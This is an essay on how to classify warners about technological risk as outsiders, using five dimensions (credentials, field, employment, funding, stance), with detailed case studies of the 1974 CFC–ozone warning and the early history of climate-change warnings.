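# What counts as an outsider when classifying warnings about technological risk

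## The argument from past warnings, and five ways to be an outsider

A warning about technological risk is a public claim that a technology will or may cause serious harm, made before the harm is generally acknowledged. The person who makes it is the warner. Nobody can check a new warning against the outcome, so people often judge how seriously to take it by looking at how earlier warnings turned out. Both sides of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) do this, and both tend to discuss the record of outsiders, people who in one sense or another did not belong to the group whose opinion counted.

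### The argument and its two versions

The argument is that a warning comes from outsiders, past warnings from outsiders mostly turned out right, and so this one is probably right too. In the opposite version, past warnings from outsiders mostly turned out wrong, so this one is probably wrong.

This is an inference from a frequency. The set of past cases that supplies the frequency is the reference class: the cases from whose record one estimates the chance that a new case will turn out the same way. An insurer who sets a premium for a driver of nineteen looks at accidents among other drivers of about that age, and would arrive at a different premium by looking at all drivers in the same town. With warnings the sum is just as simple. If the class holds twenty past warnings and five of them held up, a new warning of the same kind starts with a chance of one in four, before anyone has looked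 at its content. (Choosing the class is a good deal harder than dividing five by twenty.)

A warning counts as having held up if later evidence, of a kind the relevant specialists accept, confirmed the harm or the mechanism that would have caused it. The definition includes the mechanism to cover warnings that people heeded, since a ban may prevent the harm while still allowing researchers to measure the mechanism.

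Two former White House security officials, Clarke and Eddy, published the favourable version of the argument in a 2017 commentary for the technology site GeekWire. They wrote that humanity "has a long history of ignoring seers carrying accurate messages of our doom". Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after the people responsible for its O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, had warned that the seals could fail. They then turn to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects that a machine much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. They ask, but do not answer, whether he is a modern version of Cassandra, the Trojan princess who foresaw her city's fall and whom nobody believed.

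Their book, also from 2017, has more cases. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), a review, counts seven studies of accurate forecasts of disaster. Because these cases were selected for accuracy, they can't show how often ignored warners are right. Estimating that would also require cases of ignored warners who were wrong. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) grants the pair above-average skill in picking warnings to investigate, but doubts that they explained how they did it.

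The book is also difficult to use in support of outsiders. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* quotes Clarke as saying at a public event that only a "recognized, acknowledged expert" on the subject of the warning can count as a Cassandra. Big Think likewise describes the Cassandras as always being experts whom other experts dismiss. So the book's record, whatever it is worth, is of experts who failed to persuade, and we can learn very little from it about people who lacked the expertise.

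Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) gives the unfavourable version of the argument from past warnings. It compares Yudkowsky, "a self-taught researcher", with Paul Ehrlich, the Stanford biologist whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass famine. World population has since grown from three and a half billion to over eight billion, and the famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. The newsletter concludes that history will prove Yudkowsky just as wrong. It also offers arguments that don't depend on the comparison with Ehrlich, for instance that chess is a poor model for a contest between people and machines. The historical argument rests on a single case, which fits poorly because a Stanford biologist is hardly an outsider in the sense that a self-taught researcher is.

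James Lewis gives a longer list of failures in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, all of which he says proved wrong, and mentions famine, overpopulation and peak oil. He makes no claim about outsiders as such, but one of his entries shows how much the count of failures depends on how predictions are judged. In 2019 a pundit predicted a pandemic that would kill tens of millions of people within a short period. Covid-19 followed, and Lewis counts the prediction as a failure because, by his figure, seven million people died of it in three years. Someone else might well have judged the pundit right about the hazard and wrong about the number of deaths.

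*Don't Pause AI Research*, an article in *Reason* magazine, cites several people as failed prophets. S. Dillon Ripley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct before 2000. Colin Campbell, a petroleum geologist, predicted in 2002 that war and starvation would follow a peak in oil production. Both were insiders by most tests. Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who spoke about nuclear war in 1963, is closer to what people usually mean by an outsider. But he gave odds of about three to one against human survival to the end of the century, so humanity's survival is only weak evidence against his forecast.

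People who argue from past warnings often don't list them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that such an example may only "activate a long list of stored moral panics" in the reader. If so, the reference class is whatever cases the reader remembers, and nobody has counted them. In *the doomers were right* (October 2025), the blogger algon33 sets out the same argument using television, coffee shops, textile machines and Socrates' complaint about books and memory, then replies that many past warnings of this sort came true.

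### Outside of what?

"Outsider" has no definite meaning until one says what the person is outside of. Suppose that eight of the twenty warnings above came from people without a doctorate, and that one of those eight was among the five borne out. Suppose also that ten of the twenty came from people with no post in the institutions that advised the government, and that four of those ten were borne out. A critic who defines outsiders as people without a doctorate will correctly report that they are right one time in eight, while a supporter who defines them as people without such a post will correctly report four times in ten.

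The historians of science Oren Harman and Michael Dietrich (2006) concede in *Outsiders as Innovators in the Life Sciences* that "there are many ways to be an 'outsider'". They count only people who trained or worked in another discipline before moving into biology, and expressly leave out religion, ethnicity, gender and character. Even with this narrow definition, they need the extra category of "insider-outsider" for people like Ilya Metchnikoff, who moved from developmental biology to immunology. They also point out that a discipline has to exist before anyone can be outside it. Biology took much of the nineteenth century to become a discipline with its own societies, journals and degrees, so it is hard to say what discipline Gregor Mendel, a clergyman with little or no formal training in biology, was outside of.

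Popular writing tends to use the term more loosely. *The genius of the amateur*, in Works in Progress, says outsiders may come from another discipline, work outside established institutions, or be early in their careers. Einstein qualifies because he was a patent examiner in 1905, though he had a degree in physics. Venki Ramakrishnan qualifies because he moved from physics to biology in his thirties, and Werner Heisenberg because he was 25. The three were chosen for their great success and have little else in common. One cannot tell from their careers whether distance from a field, distance from an institution or youth helped.

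Different senses of "outsider" can be measured separately. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 research problems that 26 firms had failed to solve and had put before an online network of up to 80,000 scientists, with a prize for a solution. They distinguished technical marginality, the distance between a solver's own expertise and the field of the problem, from social marginality, the distance from the establishment of the solver's profession. They measured the first by the solvers' own assessment and the second by a rough proxy, whether the solver was a woman, because earlier studies had placed women in the outer circle of science. Each kind of marginality was independently associated with a higher chance of winning, which is a good reason to record the two separately. The study is weak evidence about warnings,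 because the firms knew in advance what a solution would have to do and could test whatever arrived, and nobody is in that position with a warning about the future.

### The establishment, the developers and the five dimensions

The establishment consists of the researchers and institutions that officials relied on to judge the technology at the time of the warning. They can be identified by who sat on the advisory committees, who wrote the reports that officials commissioned and whom the officials cited. The developers are the companies or agencies that build, sell or promote the technology, and they may also belong to the establishment. In the Challenger case, NASA belonged to both groups because it ran the shuttle programme and also judged whether the shuttle was safe to fly. A drug regulator with its own laboratories is part of the establishment but is not a developer.

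A warner can stand outside in five ways.

| Dimension | The warner is outside if he or she... | Record to check |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | lacks the research training that members of the establishment have | Degrees and research posts |
| Field | published no research in the specialty that studies the hazard before giving the warning | Publication lists |
| Employment | holds no post in the institutions that make up the establishment | Staff and committee lists |
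| Funding | draws money from sources other than those that normally fund the specialty | Grants, accounts, acknowledgements |
| Stance | campaigns publicly against the policy the establishment supports, or belongs to a movement it regards as partisan | Petitions, lawsuits, testimony, memberships |

Two readers will apply these rules the same way only if they agree on some borderline cases. Credentials cover only the level of training, so where the establishment consists of people with doctorates, a doctorate in any science makes a warner an insider. Considering the subject of the degree as well would count the same fact twice, since field already covers it. For field, one earlier research paper in the specialty is enough to make a warner an insider, but the publication that contains the warning does not count. If the specialty did not exist yet, as with Mendel, the entry is "undefined". A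 post means a job or a formal appointment, such as a seat on an advisory committee. If a warner's work has money from both kinds of source, the larger share decides. For stance, one documented petition, lawsuit or public demand for a different policy counts as campaigning, but describing a danger does not.

An invented case shows how the scores can differ. A physicist at a university finds that a common food colouring breaks down under shop lighting into a compound that she believes causes cancer, and says so in a magazine. The government relies on the food agency's own laboratory and on toxicologists at three medical schools, none of them at her university, so the laboratory and the toxicologists are the establishment. The developers are the firms that make and sell the colouring. The agency and the food industry pay for nearly all research on additives, while the physicist's funding comes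 from a company that makes optical instruments.

She is an insider by credentials, because she has a doctorate, as the toxicologists do. She is an outsider by field, because she has published nothing on the safety of additives. She is also an outsider by employment, and by funding, since makers of optical instruments do not normally pay for toxicology. She is an insider by stance, because her article describes a danger without demanding a ban and she belongs to no campaign. A spokesman for the manufacturers can therefore accurately call her a physicist who has strayed into toxicology, and her supporters can as accurately call her a professor with a doctorate.

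### When to score, and whom

Each warner is scored as of the date of their first public warning, because success changes people's positions. Warners whose claims gain acceptance often publish more on them, win grants from the usual agencies and join government advisory committees, so scoring them twenty years later would classify them as insiders. This would remove the outsiders who were right from the outsider category and leave only those who were wrong. The philosopher Laura Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, describes such a reversal in geology, where advocates of continental drift were ridiculed through the first half of the twentieth century but celebrated after 1967 as early champions of plate tectonics.

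Later changes are recorded separately, with their dates. If the physicist joins a consumer group two years after her article and petitions for a ban, her stance at the time of the warning remains "inside", and the petition is recorded as a later change.

Employment and funding each have a second entry, which records whether the person also stood outside the developers. The physicist did on both. If her grants had come from the firm that makes the colouring, she would be inside on funding, because the food industry normally pays for this research, and she would be warning against her own funder's interest. If they had come from a firm that sells a rival colouring, she would still be inside on funding, but she would be outside the developers of the colouring she criticised, and her funder would stand to gain. A single score for funding would not distinguish these two cases, and a reader needs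 that distinction to judge her motives. The second entry matters for employment too, as with the engineers who warned about the O-rings, who worked for the contractor that built the boosters.

The score applies to the person, not the claim. Gradowski mentions Luc Montagnier, who won a Nobel Prize for the discovery of HIV, among the proponents of nonviral theories of AIDS. Montagnier was not an outsider by training or field, however far such theories are from accepted medicine.

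### Why the names people called each other do not count

It would be much less work to look up what people called the warner at the time, but the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) gave a reason to distrust that method in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. He studied how scientists separate science from non-science in practice, whereas philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. He used the term boundary-work for the way scientists attribute selected characteristics to science to set it apart, in public, from a rival activity. Authority, jobs, research money and freedom from political control may all depend on where they draw the line.

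Gieryn's first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the Victorian period and wanted more public support for science. The church and the engineers both stood in his way, the engineers because their steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to laboratories. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the church, but as theoretical, and as a form of culture that needs no practical justification, when he argued against the engineers. The two descriptions were hard to reconcile, but each suited the opponent. Gieryn found a similar shift in a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. Its panel separated basic university research from the technology that was reaching the Soviet Union in order to ward off government controls on publication, but stressed how much technology owed to that research when defending the research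 budget.

The quarrel between anatomists and phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is closer to the subject of warnings, because one side lost the right to call itself scientific. Phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull, and until about 1820 the public regarded the best known of them as men of science. Their critics held that only people with the proper training could judge claims about the brain. William Hamilton, a philosopher on the anatomists' side, challenged the phrenologist George Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on the doctrine. Combe answered that the experts had already declared their contempt and could not be impartial, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. He lost the dispute: Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement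 of Science did not let him form a section. Some phrenological ideas nevertheless passed into physiological psychology without him.

Combe also compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose discoveries the experts of their day had at first rejected. He used this favourable version of the argument from past outsiders to defend a false doctrine, about two hundred years before the argument was applied to AI.

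Gieryn concludes that when scientists want to keep authority and resources to themselves, they define rivals as outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". He does not accuse them of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, and Tyndall could believe both of his descriptions. The label may even be deserved, as the anatomists had posts and reputations to protect and were also right about skulls. A label is evidence of who felt threatened and what they stood to lose. But we can't use it to score someone as an outsider, because an opponent could then make any warner an outsider by saying so, and the reference class would fill up with people the establishment disliked.

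Gradowski had the same difficulty with the word "fringe", which people mostly use to dismiss a theory, and her remedy is similar. She proposes measuring how far a theory is absent from its discipline's peer-reviewed journals, which doesn't require deciding whether the theory is true. The equivalent for warners is to classify them by their academic degrees, publications, employers and grants. This is even more necessary for ozone, climate and AI, where the participants themselves disagree about who the outsiders are.

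On the stance dimension, a warner is an outsider if he or she belongs to a movement that the establishment regards as partisan. This is the only dimension on which the establishment's opinion affects the score. So that a warner doesn't become an outsider just by being called partisan, the opinion must be about the movement as a whole and must have been recorded before the warning.

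## The ozone warning of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that chemists at General Motors developed into an industrial product around 1930. They do not burn, do not poison people and react with almost nothing, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and later spray cans. In June 1974 F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that these gases would thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They were right and shared a Nobel Prize in 1995. The person in this case who was furthest from any institution was a third man, who had told readers not to worry about CFCs. The case still appeals to people who think outsiders deserve a hearing, because Rowland spent about ten years as something of an outcast.

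### Lovelock's measurement and his reassurance

James Lovelock had studied chemistry, taken a doctorate in medicine and held a research post in London before he began working independently in a Wiltshire village. He had invented the electron capture detector, which can detect some gases in air at one part in a trillion. In an interview recorded in 2001, Lovelock explained that he first measured CFCs to settle an argument about haze. He thought the summer haze over his village smelled like Los Angeles smog, while friends at the weather service attributed it to farming. CFCs have no natural source, so extra CFCs in the haze would mean it came from cities. He found three times as much CFC in the haze as in clear air. But he also found CFCs in the wind off the Atlantic in the west of Ireland, and he wondered whether they were crossing from America or building up everywhere.

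Lovelock applied to the British research councils for support to measure CFCs from the *Shackleton*, a research ship bound for Antarctica. The reviewers turned him down. One of them, a senior chemist, called the proposal bogus because such inert gases would be hard to measure even at parts per million, and Lovelock claimed he could measure them at parts per trillion. Staff at the Natural Environment Research Council could not overrule the reviewers, but they gave him a place on the ship and his fare home from Montevideo. He built the apparatus for a few hundred pounds. On the 1971 voyage he found CFCs all the way south. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer 2020) reports that he concluded the gases had no sink, meaning no process that removes them from the air, and were accumulating.

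James Lovelock wanted to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as tracers to follow how air moves between the hemispheres. When he published his results in 1973, he saw "no conceivable hazard" in them. Today in Science History quotes that phrase and credits him with detecting CFCs first.

The reviewers had misjudged the instrument, so the story supports a complaint about how panels treat people who work alone, though it isn't evidence that such people see dangers sooner. Lovelock measured CFCs and correctly inferred that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, but he did not work out what would happen to them higher up.

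Lovelock remained cautious after others had worked out the threat to the ozone layer. Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, reports that he found the campaign for a ban "missionary" and asked for a "bit of British caution". In 1980 he and Michael Allaby, an environmental writer, argued that the evidence did not yet justify a ban, though it might later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent* discussed their complaint that a journal had rejected a commissioned article on the advice of American referees, and that others with similar views had had the same trouble. By then the United States had banned CFC propellants and was pressing European governments to follow, so Lovelock was now opposing official American policy.

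### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms (O3), while ordinary oxygen has two (O2). In the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, ultraviolet light splits O2 into single atoms, and most of these join another O2 to make ozone. Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light, which breaks it up again. Sydney Chapman described this balance in 1930, but by the 1960s his account looked incomplete. Bonolis recounts in *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland* that the air held perhaps half the ozone that Chapman's reactions implied, so something else had to be removing it. Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, showed in 1970 that nitrogen oxides speed up the removal. A year later Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, pointed out that a fleet of supersonic airliners would add more nitrogen oxides.

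Rowland and Molina began from a different question, namely what finally happens to a CFC molecule. They went through the usual ways in which gases leave the lower atmosphere. Sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and oxidation destroys nearly all compounds that contain carbon–hydrogen bonds. None of this works on CFCs. The molecules drift about for decades until some of them rise to 25 kilometres or more, above much of the ozone, where they meet ultraviolet light of very short wavelength. That light breaks off a chlorine atom. For one of the two main CFCs the reaction is:

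CCl2F2 + ultraviolet light → CClF2 + Cl

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO):

Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

The chlorine monoxide then meets one of the loose oxygen atoms, and the chlorine comes free again:

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The last two reactions together convert an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that would probably have formed another ozone molecule into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is left unchanged and can repeat the process. Rowland and Molina calculated that a single chlorine atom would destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules in this way. Industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

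Molina and Rowland estimated that chlorofluorocarbons remain in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, which makes the hazard hard to manage. Damage lags behind emissions because the molecules take so long to rise, and it continues for decades after production stops because the gas already in the lower air keeps rising.

The size of the loss was harder to calculate. Molina and Rowland gave no percentage in their *Nature* paper. They compared the chlorine from CFCs with an amount of nitric oxide from aircraft that, by an earlier estimate, would cut ozone by 6 percent. CFC production at the 1972 rate would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms into the stratosphere as there were molecules in that nitric oxide, they wrote, and chlorine destroys ozone faster. Rowland said at a press conference in September 1974 that 10 percent of the ozone layer could go within 50 years, according to *Ozone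 Warning*, a 1988 profile in the Los Angeles Times. *The Hole Story*, a sceptical 1992 article in Reason, gives the pair's estimate as 7 to 13 percent over a century and adds that later estimates swung widely. The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, expected a 5 percent loss to cause about 8,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

Two specialists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already found the chlorine cycle and presented it at a conference in Kyoto in the autumn of 1973. They had volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle in mind, and did not know of a large source of chlorine. Lovelock had found such a source but had not identified the reaction, and the two newcomers from Irvine connected his finding to the chlorine cycle.

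### Where Rowland and Molina stood in 1974

By 1974, officials had been taking advice on the ozone layer for several years because of concern about supersonic airliners. The establishment therefore consisted of National Academy committees, federal agencies such as NASA, and the few university researchers, including Johnston, whose calculations they used.

Rowland and Molina were both insiders by training. Rowland had a doctorate in chemistry from Chicago, had taught at Princeton and Kansas, and became the first chairman of Irvine's chemistry department in 1964. He gave up the chairmanship in 1970, and in 1974 he was a professor with a research group. Molina had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, where he worked with lasers, and had joined Rowland as a postdoctoral researcher.

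Neither Rowland nor Molina had worked on the atmosphere. Rowland specialized in "hot atoms", the very energetic atoms that nuclear reactions produce. In a magazine profile that UC Irvine republished, he calls the pair "real interlopers in the atmospheric field" and remembers wondering who had the "magic bullet", some elementary fact of meteorology that would immediately refute the theory. They took their results to Johnston, and nobody came up with such a fact. The editors of *Nature* had trouble finding anyone who could judge the whole paper, because chemists were unsure of the meteorology and meteorologists were unsure of the chemistry.

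Crutzen and Johnston had already published on the chemistry of stratospheric ozone, and a specialist literature was growing around the airliners. Rowland and Molina had contributed nothing to it, which makes them outsiders by field. The claim in the same profile that no science of atmospheric chemistry existed yet is therefore wrong. If it were true, the score for field would be "undefined", as it is for Mendel.

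Rowland and Molina's funding came from the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency for nuclear research. Rowland recalled in *Atmospheric Chemistry* that the commission had sponsored his radiochemistry since 1956 and that he added CFCs to his yearly proposal in 1973. The commission allowed him such changes of topic because earlier ones had produced good results. It also ran workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together, and Rowland first heard of Lovelock's measurements at one of these, in Florida in January 1972. The DOE Office of Science, which descends from the commission, now lists the discovery among the results of its funding. Because the work had federal money and none from the makers of CFCs, the two were insiders on funding and independent of the developers.

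Rowland and Molina score as outsiders on employment. This is the score most likely to surprise readers, because Rowland was a professor at a public university. But the dimension covers only posts in the institutions whose judgement officials relied on, and neither man sat on any of the advisory committees. The score also depends on counting Irvine separately from Johnston's campus at Berkeley. If any university post counts as "inside", Rowland becomes an insider, as do most of the academics in this history.

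### What followed the call for a ban

In the June paper, Rowland and Molina described a danger and asked for better estimates. They did not demand a change of policy, so on the stance dimension they began as insiders. The paper drew little response. When Rowland met Cicerone in July, they discussed how to alert companies and the government to the danger, but neither of them knew how to do it.

The September press conference, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, made headlines across the country. Over the following years Rowland argued for a ban on CFCs before Congress and half a dozen state legislatures, and to any reporter who asked. Manufacturers replied that the theory was speculative, and some criticized him personally. Company officials followed him to lectures and asked hostile questions. Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on ozone in 1975 and 1976, recalled that industry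 tried to present Rowland as "just a maverick out there in the boonies". In 1977 the president of an aerosol firm suggested that the Soviet KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs.

Other scientists avoided Rowland too. Professional societies invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. He told Cicerone that no chemistry department had asked him to lecture between about 1975 and 1985. After a flurry of interest up to 1978, government and industry seldom asked him to join their panels. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the Los Angeles Times of pressure to leave him out of meetings or to bring in an industry scientist to counter him.

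Some of this had causes other than punishment for campaigning. Schummer notes that the first review committees included neither man because they were supposed to assess the claim independently, which is ordinary good practice. Cicerone thought many chemists stayed away because the subject was too new for them to feel prepared to judge it, a reason related to their field. Igor Sobolev, a consultant to an aluminium company who sat on the chemical industry's CFC panel, blamed Rowland's impatience with people who disagreed and a demand for a ban that industry considered unrealistic.

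Molina is a rough comparison for Rowland. He had the same training, the same lack of background and his name on the same paper, but he left most of the public speaking to Rowland. The historian Keynyn Brysse understood that Molina took part in more of the later scientific assessments and that people saw him as less political. When she raised this in an interview with Neil Harris, a former student of Rowland's, he thought it was probably true but was not certain (Brysse (2009), *Neil Harris*). Rowland himself told her that he was absent from the assessments because of his public stand. The difference between the two men is what we would expect if campaigning kept Rowland out of the assessments, but two careers are little evidence, and Rowland was also more senior and, by some accounts, more sarcastic.

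In 1988, for example, a public television programme booked Rowland to discuss ozone with an environmentalist and someone from DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs. A DuPont spokesman objected and, by his own account, proposed replacing one of the other two guests with a "true, objective scientist", which was a form of boundary-work. The reporter replaced Rowland with Robert Watson, who had just chaired a NASA panel on which Rowland had served.

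During this time Rowland remained an insider in other respects. The National Academy elected him a member in 1978. In 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal grants and presenting at least ten papers a year. Other researchers had cited the *Nature* paper 510 times by the end of 1987, according to Rowland (1987) in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

He became an outsider by stance because he issued a warning and then acted on it. Anyone who scored him as of 1980 and added him to a pooled count would credit campaigners with a discovery he made before he campaigned for anything.

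### The critics

DuPont spent heavily on full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975. In one, quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, the company asked for more facts before anyone "hypothesized" a valuable industry "out of existence". Its chairman called the theory "a science fiction tale". *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole* traces that remark to the trade journal *Chemical Week*. Yet from 1974 on, DuPont repeatedly said it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Schummer sees the argument over what counted as credible as partly a way to buy time. He also judges most of the industry's scientific objections very poor, and thinks the popular name "ozone war" exaggerates how many people listened to them.

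DuPont's scientists are hard to score as a group because their publications varied. A DuPont chemist with a doctorate was an insider by credentials. He was an outsider by employment, since officials did not rely on the firm to judge the hazard, and by funding, since government agencies paid for most research on the stratosphere. He would also have become an outsider by stance if he campaigned against restrictions after 1975, when a federal task force supported regulation. He could therefore have the same scores as Rowland on employment and stance. The second entry, for independence from the developers, distinguishes the two men because a developer paid the chemist's salary.

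According to LitCharts' summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, aerosol makers also responded to the task force by paying a British professor to tour the United States and denounce the research, until reporters discredited him. The summary doesn't name him, but he was Richard Scorer, a meteorologist at Imperial College London best known for his work on airflow over hills and air pollution. Under a strict reading of "the specialty that studies the hazard", Scorer was probably as much an outsider as Rowland, because knowing how air moves over a hill does not tell a scientist how fast chlorine reacts with ozone. A newspaper reader in 1975 might well have thought Scorer better qualified, since he was a long-standing professor who had spent his career studying the atmosphere, while Rowland had started only two years earlier.

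### How the evidence came in

The first tests checked whether ultraviolet light destroys CFCs at the altitudes Rowland and Molina had calculated. If it does, the concentration of the gases should fall with height in a particular way. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying empty containers whose valves opened at set pressures, and the samples closely matched the calculated curve. Other groups soon found chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) quotes Harold Schiff, a Canadian atmospheric chemist, who described how industry moved from one objection to the next as the measurements of 1975 and 1976 arrived.

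Rowland then damaged his own case. In 1976 defenders of CFCs suggested that nitrogen compounds might tie up much of the chlorine. Rowland looked into it and, without first checking the work thoroughly or showing it to reviewers, announced that his estimates of ozone loss had been 20 to 30 percent too high. The Academy, which was about to publish its report, asked for more time. Two months later Rowland found a mistake in the new calculation.

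The Academy's report came out in September 1976, and accounts of it differ. According to the profile that UC Irvine republished, it confirmed the danger and the need for a ban, and Rowland joked that the alarm now came from "a couple of crackpots and the National Academy of Science". Brooks thinks the confusion had badly weakened the conclusions, noting that the *New York Times* reported that the Academy recommended a curb on aerosols while the *Washington Post* reported that it opposed a ban. But the newspapers disagreed about regulation, and the Academy had largely supported Rowland and Molina on the chemistry, which is what matters for judging whether a warning was borne out.

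The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey later measured it with a ground instrument at Halley Bay, where observers had recorded ozone since the 1950s. In May 1985 they reported that October values had been falling since the late 1970s and by 1984 were far below those of the 1960s. NASA's satellite had also been passing over the region. Schummer writes that NASA seems to have taken the satellite's low readings for errors, while RealClimate maintains that NASA staff had noticed them before the British paper appeared.

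Rowland and Molina had not predicted this ozone hole. In 1974 they considered only reactions between gases, and wrote that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles. Those reactions turned out to be decisive over Antarctica. During the polar night, clouds of frozen water and nitric acid form in the stratosphere, and the compounds that normally hold chlorine in harmless form react on their surfaces, releasing it as Cl2. When the sun returns in spring, visible light splits the Cl2, and the freed chlorine attacks ozone as in the 1974 theory. Loose oxygen atoms are scarce in that season, so two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine and then break apart, which frees the chlorine to attack ozone again. Harris remembered that a researcher in Rowland's laboratory had earlier tried to measure one such reaction in the gas phase and kept getting inconsistent results. Both men blamed clumsiness,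 but the reaction was taking place on the surface of the apparatus.

The slow worldwide thinning they had predicted took until 1988 to confirm. Earlier studies had averaged the whole year and given most weight to the summer months, when readings vary least. Harris took the record from Arosa in Switzerland, which begins in 1926, and compared each month's average before and after 1970. The loss was in the winter months, and he found similar patterns in the records of Bismarck and Edmonton. The NASA-led panel for which he and Rowland did this work spent its meetings looking for faults in the instruments. Harris remembered Mack McFarland, who came from industry, as among the best at asking useful questions. The panel also learned that a plate in NASA's satellite instrument had been degrading and distorting its readings.

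Its figures, announced on 15 March 1988, showed that ozone over the United States had fallen by 2.3 percent between 1969 and 1987, and by up to 6.2 percent in winter. DuPont then promised to stop production. Later estimates of the loss over northern mid-latitudes were about 2 percent a decade. That is close to the rate Rowland gave, 10 percent in 50 years, but his figure was for the whole layer. Schummer judges that the early calculations overstated both the speed and the duration of the damage.

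The warning's mechanism was confirmed by about 1976 and the harm by 1988. Whether people ignored the warning in the meantime is less clear. Brooks stresses that thirteen years passed before the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, and credits the treaty to public alarm over the ozone hole. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, treat the same events as an immediate global response. The American spray-can ban came within about four years of the first headlines, which supports the second reading, at least for the United States. Officials there acted on the theory while chemistry departments were declining to hear Rowland explain it.

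### The scores

Each person is scored as of their first public statement. Lovelock's was a reassurance, and Scorer's was an attack on the warning. Lovelock and the two Irvine chemists were independent of the developers in both employment and funding. Scorer was independent in employment, but the developers paid for his tour. Lovelock's funding score is borderline because the berth and the fare home may have been worth as much as the apparatus he paid for.

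| Dimension | Lovelock, 1973 | Rowland and Molina, 1974 | Scorer, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Inside: doctorate and earlier research posts | Inside: both had doctorates in chemistry | Inside: university professor |
| Field | Outside: had measured CFCs, but not studied ozone chemistry | Outside: no earlier work on the atmosphere | Probably outside: studied airflow and pollution |
| Employment | Outside: worked for himself | Outside: held university jobs but no advisory post | Outside: post in London, none on the American bodies |
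| Funding | Outside, narrowly: lost the grant and built his own apparatus | Inside: federal research money | Outside: aerosol makers paid for the tour |
| Stance | Inside: campaigned for nothing until later | Inside: asked for no ban until after the June paper | Outside: toured against the task force's position |

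## Climate warnings and their critics

In 1938 Guy Callendar, a steam engineer who studied the weather at home in West Sussex, showed that the world was getting warmer. He argued that carbon dioxide from burning fuel was partly responsible, but he expected the warmth to do good. James Lovelock, who later measured CFCs all the way down the Atlantic, likewise saw no hazard in them. People who defend outsiders like to start the history of global warming with Callendar, while people who distrust them prefer to start with the eminent physicists who told the American public in the 1980s and 1990s that there was little to worry about.

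### What Callendar calculated

The physics was known well before 1938. Sunlight warms the ground, which gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some back down. Eunice Foote, an American who experimented at home, found in 1856 that the gas heats up strongly in the sun. In 1859 John Tyndall, the lecturer whose shifting descriptions of science Gieryn studied, traced the absorption to infrared wavelengths. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much a change in the gas would change the temperature, mainly to explain ice ages. Climatologists then lost interest in the theory, and SNAC's archival biography *G. S. Callendar* credits Callendar with reviving it.

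Callendar had a certificate in mechanics and mathematics from City and Guilds College in London. According to Physics Today's *Guy Callendar*, he then worked as a research assistant to his father, a physicist who studied steam. After his father died in 1930, he continued the steam research and began collecting weather records. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) notes that he did all his climate work on his own time.

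Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that burning fuel had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that about three quarters of it was still there. He also compared measurements of the air from around 1900 with others from about 1935. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on the paper, find his values very close to those researchers now obtain from air trapped in ice. Callendar underestimated emissions, so his estimate of three quarters is higher than the modern figure of about half.

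Next he divided the atmosphere into layers and worked out how much radiation the carbon dioxide and water vapour in them absorb. From this he calculated how much extra infrared radiation the ground would receive from the sky, and how much the ground would have to warm to get rid of the surplus. His answer was 0.003 °C a year at the rate of burning at the time, and about 2 °C if carbon dioxide doubled.

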